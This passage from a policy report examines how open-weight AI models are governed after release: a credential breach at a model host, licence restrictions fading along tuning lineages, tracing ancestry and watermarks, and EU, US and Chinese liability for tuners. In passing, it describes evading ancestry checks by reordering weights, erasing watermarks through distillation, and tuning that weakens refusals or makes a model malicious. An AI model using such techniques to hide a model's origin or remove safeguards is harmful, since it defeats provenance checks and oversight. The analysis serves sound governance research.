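Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-session records collected to improve or run a model. Some of those records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these credentials to plant a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace, exposing the model's users to attack.

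Notion, which makes workplace software, found that the attackers had accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). This seems to conflict with Fireworks' finding that no prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service, which runs models for customers. The likely explanation is that Notion also sent Fireworks transcripts in separate jobs that classified how customers used AI. A company's promise not to store data may cover only some of its services, so customers have to check each one.

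Notion learned of an incident on 2 November, nine days after Fireworks detected the second break-in. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Four days later, Fireworks warned Notion that the attackers might already have seen customer data. Fireworks has since replaced compromised credentials, moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment and temporarily stopped customers from transferring datasets themselves.

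Fireworks attributes the attacks to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen such thefts lead to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. The thefts also weaken oversight, because a host that checks its customers' identities will find an honest company's name on an account a criminal is using.

Closed providers, like companies that host open models, hold customer data that criminals can steal. Running a model on one's own machines avoids the risk of theft from a provider, but then no host can install a fix or notice misuse. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that model hubs are also targets.

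### Licences, use policies and model cards

Three kinds of document are supposed to accompany every copy of a model. The licence sets legal conditions for using the weights, the acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, and the model card describes the model on its hub page.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) analysed 77 clauses from seven licences that restrict how people use a model. Almost all the licences addressed discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly every clause simply prohibited a use. Such licences also try to bind later users. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces a clause requiring anyone who distributes the model or a tuned version to include the same restrictions in their own licence and notify the next user. The licence for the image model Stable Diffusion asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the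 latest version, which is the closest a licence comes to requiring people to install a fix.

Most popular models come with nothing like this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

| What the model came with | Number of models | Share |
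|---|---|---|
| A model card of some kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information overstates how much the cards disclose, because much of that information is a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone tested the model or when its safeguards failed. More popular models were no better documented than others. The cards also rarely explained in any standard way whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs, so a buyer could not tell which other models' faults to check for.

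Chae and colleagues found that 307 of the 500 models used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These let people use the weights for any purpose, so a developer that adds a separate list of forbidden uses is trying to withdraw permission it has already given. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link and never agreed to. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as prominent families whose licences don't restrict users' behaviour. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, so it has hardly any contractual basis for objecting to how people use the model's hacking skills.

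A well-drafted licence might also fail. Licences of this kind rely on copyright, which requires a human author, and no court has settled whether a table of weights qualifies. It is also unclear what counts as a derivative of a model. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Central Kurdish speech models tuned from weights that carried a ban on commercial use. The base model's code had a permissive MIT licence, so a developer who checked only the code would have missed the ban. Users also have to guess whether storing the Kurdish models' weights at lower precision counts as making a derivative.

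Chae and colleagues want developers to replace this patchwork with standard use policies, licences that incorporate them, and a standard safety card covering a model's ancestry and test results. This would help companies that want to follow the rules and give a hub clearer grounds for removing a model, but it would do very little to stop criminals.

### How restrictions get lost

Licences that restrict use depend on each tuner copying the restrictions into the next release. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked whether this happens in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They extracted about 1.03 million links between models, such as tuning, compression and merging, from an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. They then used a program to find ethical restrictions in each model's licence information. Judged against human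 assessments, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed.

They identified 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 of their descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction fell by half about every 1.31 steps. Put as a formula, the share after h steps is roughly

2^(−h / 1.31)

which gives about a fifth after three steps.

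Xu and colleagues also found that an auditor could work out from public information which restrictions applied for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose to around half over the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the governance horizon because at least 80% of models beyond it lack sufficient evidence. Few businesses use a model with seven ancestors, though. Cursor and Harvey both tuned Moonshot's models directly, so the 38% figure matters more for companies like them.

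Losing a notice does not cancel the restriction. A tuner who leaves the notice out may be breaking the licence, and the original terms may still bind the next user, who has no way of knowing. The audit covers only family links between models that the researchers could find in public information, so it probably undercounts the lost notices.

Merging creates a further problem because it combines the weights of several models, whose licences may conflict. When only some of the parent models had ethical restrictions, 6.6% of the merged models were released under a more permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

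For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, a repository of Python software. Licence restrictions weakened there too over the first few steps, but they did not collapse over later ones. A Python program has to list the packages it depends on in machine-readable form in order to run, whereas a tuned model can run without naming its base model.

A hub could automatically copy a missing restriction from each model to its descendants. In the researchers' simulations, this moved the horizon only if the hub enforced it almost everywhere, since many family trees begin with a model that has no declared terms to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare terms worked better and helped even with moderate enforcement. Uploaders could still declare the wrong terms, and the rule would not cover models that people share elsewhere.

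### Inferring a model's ancestry

If a tuner doesn't name the base model, its weights may give it away. Tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a tuned model stays very similar to its base. Two models trained separately from random starting points have no such similarity. For two unrelated matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 random numbers, the correlation is typically about

1 / √(8,192 × 8,192) = 1 / 8,192 ≈ 0.0001

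A correlation of 0.9 between two models' matrices is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. Real weights aren't purely random, so researchers also compare models known to be unrelated. The difference between the tuned and base matrices can also show how someone tuned the model. If they added a rank-16 adapter to the base, the difference will have a rank of at most 16.

Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. One of these tests, by Nikolic and colleagues, needs only the models' answers. In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, it found 80–90% of the real family links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were correct.

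That is good enough to investigate a suspected case, but not to screen every model on a hub. If a test wrongly linked one in a thousand unrelated models to a given base, it would produce about 2,000 false matches for that base alone across the two million repositories that Xu and colleagues examined. Mapping every relationship on Hugging Face would also take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be added each day.

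Some descendants are harder to recognise. Merged models have more than one parent, and current methods can't accurately measure how much each contributed. A model distilled from another may share none of its weights or even its design, so comparing weights would not settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. A tuner can also hide a model's origin by reordering its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes a simple comparison of matrices unreliable. Outsiders could not have identified Composer 2's base by comparing weights, because Cursor never published them.

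### Marking weights and outputs

Developers can also mark a model in advance. A common way to watermark text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are favoured, the test statistic is

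z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 140 favoured tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred million texts.

Watermarking works for a closed provider because the provider runs the program that picks each word. A person who downloads the weights can run a different program and leave the watermark out. Developers have therefore tried training the watermark into the weights. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which such watermarks became undetectable after tuning, merging or compression. The volunteer who compressed the claims assistant could have erased such a watermark by accident.

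Other marks identify the model instead of its text. A developer can add a faint pattern of noise to the weights and look for it later in a suspected copy, or train the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. The second kind of mark is a harmless backdoor, but a buyer whose scanner finds it can't easily tell it from a dangerous one. Some of these marks are hard to remove by any single method, but distillation or a combination of methods can defeat them.

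Cryptographic proofs of training would be stronger, because a developer could prove that it had followed a certain procedure, such as leaving out a class of harmful data, without revealing the rest of the training process. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights currently takes far too much computing. None of these methods has reached ordinary practice. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of any method for tracing models.

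### Watching models already in use

In March 2026 the American standards agency NIST published NIST AI 800-4, a report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems. Tse and colleagues cite it on the basic problem with open weights, which is that the developer has no central point from which to see how people use, change or share a model once they have downloaded it.

Developers of open-weight models have some indirect ways to learn how people misuse them after release. They can study how people abuse comparable closed models, whose providers can see the requests, and assume that someone is trying the same things with downloaded models. They can also test tuned versions that people upload to hubs, and companies can share warnings and incident reports.

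In the insurance example, the cloud host might be the first to see the phrase in a real document, since it handles requests for many customers. If the host shared the phrase, the first insurer could search its own records for it, even without knowing which base model it was running.

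## Who is legally responsible for a tuned model

A developer, a tuning company, a volunteer, a cloud host and two insurers all had a part in the insurance claims assistant. If it harmed a policyholder, a court would decide which of them was responsible. Laws about AI models mostly address whoever trained the base model, and laws about defective products mostly address whoever sold the finished product, so a tuner can end up outside both. The European Union has done the most to settle when a tuner takes on a developer's duties.

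### The AI Act's duties for model providers

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. This includes providers of free models and those based outside the EU, so Moonshot and Z.ai are providers just as Mistral is. The European Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to do so. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

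A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". The Commission can also put a smaller model in this class.

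Every provider must document the model for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the model has systemic risk, its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although protection against theft does little once anyone can download the weights.

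Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare either kind of documentation or appoint a representative, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the data summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. The exemptions don't apply if the model has systemic risk.

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require credit to the original developer, but it may not limit use to research or make large users negotiate a separate licence. GLM-5.3's MIT licence meets this standard. Kimi K3's does not, since some large companies need an agreement with Moonshot. K2.5's licence is harder to classify. According to Digital Applied (2026), it requires companies with monthly revenue above $20 million to display the model's name, which is arguably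 just a form of credit.

The licence hardly matters for the strongest models. K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would pass the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot had already trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is very likely above the threshold, and Moonshot would owe the full set of duties under any licence.

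The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a recall, though this would not reach downloaded copies. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

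Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI and Mistral have signed it and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### When a tuner becomes a provider

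The Act does not specify when tuning makes someone the provider of a new model. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the tuner used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the base took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is

4 × 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

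The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. A fixed number would cover modest changes to large models but miss drastic changes to small ones.

A tuner who crosses the threshold must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that both companies may have to comply, because the original developer keeps its own duties. If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the tuned model does too, and the tuner also takes on the heavier duties.

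#### Cursor and Harvey

By Cursor's figures, its own training of Composer 2.5 used about 5.7 times as much computing as training the base model did (85/15), which is 17 times the threshold.

Cursor may not count computing the way the Commission does. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to changes in the weights. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate attempts, and Cursor could argue that this computing doesn't count. But Cursor would cross the threshold even if only 6% of its added computing counted. For Composer 2, where the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, 11% of the added computing would have to count.

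Cursor is therefore very probably the provider of Composer 2.5 under the guidelines. It never published the weights, but offering a model inside a product also counts as placing it on the market. Because the weights are private, the open-source exemptions don't apply. Cursor could argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but the Commission treats code as a kind of text, and Composer inherited broad abilities from Kimi.

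Cursor may also have crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For this threshold, the Commission counts computing more broadly, including the computing used to generate private training data. K2 has about 32 billion active weights, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 7.5% of Composer 2.5's total, as BestHub read Cursor's chart, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵, four times the threshold. K2.5 itself would be at about 6 × 10²⁴, so on these figures tuning took the model from below the threshold to well above it. Cursor would then have had two weeks to notify the Commission once it knew the model would cross the threshold. However, the estimate rests on a promotional chart, and Cursor has not explained how it counted the computing.

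Harvey is in a different position. It and Fireworks used at most 216,000 chip-hours to tune K3. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total was

216,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP

If K3 took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is at least 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than four times what Harvey used. Harvey would then be building on someone else's model without becoming the provider of a new one. If a tuning job exceeded the threshold, the companies involved might dispute which of them was the tuner. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, which matters for hosted tuning.

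#### When the original figure is unknown

Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. If a tuner can't find out or estimate that figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose base model.

For the base in the example above, the threshold would fall from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 40. A company that added 10²³ FLOP would become a provider only because the developer had not disclosed the base's training compute. Tuners can often avoid this by estimating that figure themselves, since the formula needs only the active weights and the number of training tokens, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. If a supplier withholds required information, the tuner can also report it through a channel the Commission has opened, according to The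 Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The rule also has a gap for models that several companies tune in turn. If five companies each add 30% as much computing as the original model took, none of them crosses the threshold, even though together they add one and a half times the original computing.

#### Duties that depend on use

A tuner below the threshold can still have duties because of what its product does. If a company uses a tuned Qwen model to rank job applicants, it may be providing a high-risk AI system, however little computing the tuning took. Under Article 25 of the Act, these duties can pass to a business that changes a system's purpose or sells it under its own name. An amendment this summer, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

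The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, it has also been illegal to offer a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images. These rules address the best-documented harm from open image models, but they are harder to apply to someone who uploads only a model's weights, because the ban covers complete systems.

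### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission can fine a provider under the AI Act, but the fine does not compensate anyone the model has harmed. Victims can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. They must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

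K3, GLM-5.3 and Composer 2.5 came out too early for the new rules, so the 1985 rules still govern them. But a product that someone substantially modifies counts as new when it goes back on the market. If a company tunes K3 heavily in 2027 and sells the result, the new rules can apply to the tuned version.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had adopted its law. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

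#### Substantial modification

A tuner becomes the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it commercially. Existing product-safety rules may define what is substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Neither condition depends on the amount of computing used, so a small tuning job that weakened a model's refusals could qualify.

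The foresight condition fits open weights badly. OpenAI deliberately tuned gpt-oss for harm before release, so it foresaw that others might do the same. If the condition is read literally, a developer that assesses risks more thoroughly keeps more responsibility, because fewer changes count as substantial.

It is even harder to decide whether a tuned model is still within the developer's control. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A victim's lawyer could so argue that the tuned version never left the developer's control. If a court agreed, the developer could not escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release.

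Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making this possible or not forbidding it. A licence that expressly permits changes goes further, so it could count as consent. But the recitals also describe the rule as a fair way to divide risk, and a developer who has never heard of a tuner has no real control over what the tuner does. Courts will probably find the argument about control more persuasive, but none has ruled on it yet.

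A tuner can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product its modification did not affect. If the base model contained a backdoor, the tuner could show that the untuned model reacts to the same trigger. Bad medical advice would be much harder to trace, because even an adapter that leaves the original weights untouched influences every answer.

If both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A tuner with safety test results from before and after its work could defend itself much better than one that never ran the tests.

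#### Free software outside commerce

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption probably covers a hobbyist who tunes a model for fun and uploads it to a hub and, in principle, a non-profit such as Ai2. If a company builds the hobbyist's model into a product and sells it, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model.

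Commercial developers can't rely on the exemption just because the download is free. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, and Moonshot sells access to the same models it gives away. K3's licence also restricts some commercial users, so it may not count as free software. It is also uncertain whether a file of weights alone is a product, because the directive covers software but excludes mere information and source code, and it does not mention weights. A complete assistant that runs on those weights is clearly covered.

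An open-weight developer also has a reason to keep publishing fixes. A manufacturer that can supply updates may be liable if it fails to provide one needed to keep the product safe, but it generally isn't liable if it offers the update and the owner doesn't install it. The developer of the flawed model in the insurance example could therefore protect itself by promptly releasing a corrected version.

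The MIT licence disclaims all liability, but under the directive no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. However, a business that builds a small software company's tuned model into its product can agree not to recover its losses from that company.

#### Harms the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to private property or data. A patient who took a dangerous dose on a tuned model's advice could have a case. A policyholder whose claim the assistant wrongly rejected would not be covered, because the loss is purely financial. Privacy breaches and discrimination are not covered either. Someone injured in an attack carried out with a model's help could sue in principle, but would have to show that the model was defective and not just useful to the attacker.

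Other claims depend mostly on national law. The European Commission planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Britain may follow the EU on product liability. In October, its Law Commission proposed strict liability for software and AI, and the consultation runs until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

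### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes both the original training run and any later tuning. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing. The law therefore probably doesn't cover someone who lightly tunes a frontier model.

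Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliated companies. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

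The revenue threshold exempts universities, most tuners, and any laboratory that has raised billions but sells little. Such a laboratory could release weights as dangerous as a large company's without having to publish a safety framework.

The computing threshold may matter more for open weights. By the formula above, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it is almost certainly below the threshold unless Moonshot used several times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Composer 2.5, at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, would also be below it. The model that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI uses ten times as much compute as Composer 2.5, so it would be above the threshold. Since SpaceX owns Cursor, the revenue threshold would not exempt that model.

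#### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a federal replacement. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that also applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would have required them to publish safety plans, disclose risk assessment results before each release, and admit licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

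The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill bases a company's duties on what its system can do. Companies that train frontier models would have the most duties, and companies that only use other firms' tools the fewest. A company like Cursor falls between these groups, and its duties would depend on how officials applied the definition of a frontier model.

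Another part of the original draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and they could enforce general laws such as consumer protection laws. Tuning is a form of training, so a state probably couldn't write its own rules for tuners during that time.

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majority.

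#### Negligence and product law

A tuner that no AI law covers can still face an ordinary lawsuit. In most American states, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a company tunes a medical chatbot and could compare its safety before and after for $5,000. If skipping the test left a 1% chance of a $2 million injury, the expected loss would be $20,000, and the company should have run the test. The numbers are invented, but the risk is well known. Since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that harmless tuning can weaken refusals, a professional tuner can hardly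 call the problem unforeseeable.

Under product liability law, a company can sometimes be liable for harm even if it was not careless, but American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. That case concerned a finished app, whereas a company that publishes only weights could argue that it supplied a component. Suppliers of sound components are usually not responsible for what others build with them, but this defence would be weaker if the component itself were defective.

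Claims over deliberate misuse are the hardest to win. A court may decide that the criminal's own act, not the release of the weights, caused the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable enough. Published warnings about a model's hacking capabilities would help a victim show that the crime was foreseeable. Even then, the victim would have to trace the attack to a particular model. An anonymous tuner may also be impossible to find or unable to pay damages.

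### China's governance framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework is nonbinding guidance, but it has some influence because Chinese regulators have used the committee's technical documents when reviewing generative AI services.

The committee has shown interest in open models before. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework's 2025 edition refined the classification of risks and began grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in China about the abuse of open-source models.

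Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants open-source developers and the communities that share their models to work more closely together. TC260 recommends stronger rules on disclosing risks, clear lists of prohibited uses, and agreement about who has which security obligations. Giving communities a role makes sense because a hub such as ModelScope can act on a tuned model that the original developer has never seen. But the recommendation does not assign these obligations, so a victim could not use it to establish who must pay.

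China's binding rules apply mainly to services. Under measures in force since 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China is responsible for the content the AI produces and may have to pass a security assessment. The measures don't apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company that tunes Qwen and launches a chatbot therefore has more duties than a developer that only uploads weights.

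### Computing thresholds and tests of behaviour

Regulators like compute thresholds because a company can estimate how much compute it will use before training begins, and an auditor can check the figure against hardware records. But the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It is an especially poor measure of how much tuning has changed a model's safety.

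Betley, Tan and colleagues made a model malicious by tuning it on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, tuning a 32-billion-weight model on them would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For a base model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the one-third threshold is more than two million times higher. But a company could cross the threshold without making a model any more dangerous, for example by training it on weather reports.

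Basing duties on capability, as the FRONTIER Act would, fixes only part of this. It would catch a tuner who made a model much better at hacking, but miss the model trained on insecure code, which became malicious without becoming more capable, and any model whose only change was that it stopped refusing harmful requests. Comparing safety tests from before and after tuning can catch those cases, but a company learns the result only after paying for the training.

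The two methods could work together. Compute is a sensible basis for deciding who writes documentation, because a company that used a lot of compute to tune a model probably also used a lot of new data. Safety duties should depend on how the tuned model behaves. The Commission could already do this, since its test is whether there is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third compute threshold is only a guide. It could announce that removing a model's safeguards counts as such a change. At present, however, its FAQ tells tuners that they become providers "specifically" when they exceed that threshold.

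Responsibility is clearer when the original developer changes a model, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life. So if GLM-5.2 has systemic risk, Z.ai's duty to assess that risk continued through the training that produced GLM-5.3. Another company doing the same training might have had no obligations under the guidelines if it used less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

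### The case for sparing small tuners

Legal costs don't shrink with the size of a tuning job. If documentation, legal advice and a representative in the EU cost $50,000, they would add about 12% to the roughly $430,000 that Harvey may have spent on computing. A clinic that spent $2,000 on an adapter in a neglected language would see its total cost rise to 26 times that amount, and would probably give up.

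Some tuners would switch to a closed provider and lose control of their data. Others would publish anonymously or exclude Europe from their licences, leaving regulators knowing less than before. The rules would also burden people who tune models to make them safer, or less censored, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, while criminals would ignore the rules. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said many European businesses modify existing models and should not bear undue burdens for small changes.

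This is a strong reason not to give every tuner a developer's full duties, but a weak reason to require no safety checks at all, because running an existing set of tests twice costs far less than a legal department. Regulators could limit the requirement to tuners who publish their models or serve many customers, and let hosted tuning services run the tests for them. Biological tests are an exception, since few small companies have the expertise to run them and publishing the questions could be dangerous. A small tuner would need the original developer or a public institute to run these tests.

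### Responsibilities by role

Here the developer trains the base model, the host stores or runs a model for others without selling it as its own, and the deployer uses a finished system in its business. One company can have several roles. Cursor, for example, both tunes and sells Composer.

| Law or guidance | Developer | Tuner | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full provider duties, with fewer for open-source models without systemic risk | Provider duties for its changes, normally above a third of the base's computing | Not the provider of a model that someone else uploads | Duties depend on the use, and most high-risk ones start in December 2027 |
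| EU Product Liability Directive, for products from 9 December 2026 | Liable for defects if it supplied the model commercially | Liable as manufacturer after a substantial modification | Liable mainly if it imports the product, or distributes it and can't name a responsible company | Not liable merely for using a product |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Covered if its model is large enough, with most duties for large companies | Usually outside, unless its own training reaches frontier scale | No duties for hosting alone | No duties for use alone |
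| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits for frontier models | Depends on whether it counts as training a frontier model | No clear separate role | Lightest duties |
| American negligence and product law | Possible liability for defects in the base | Possible liability for careless tuning | Possible liability for its own carelessness | Possible liability for careless use |
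| China's Framework 3.0 (guidance) | Should disclose risks and state prohibited uses | No binding duties, but binding rules apply if it offers a public service | Sharing communities should help set rules and prevent misuse | No binding duties, but binding rules apply if it offers a public service |
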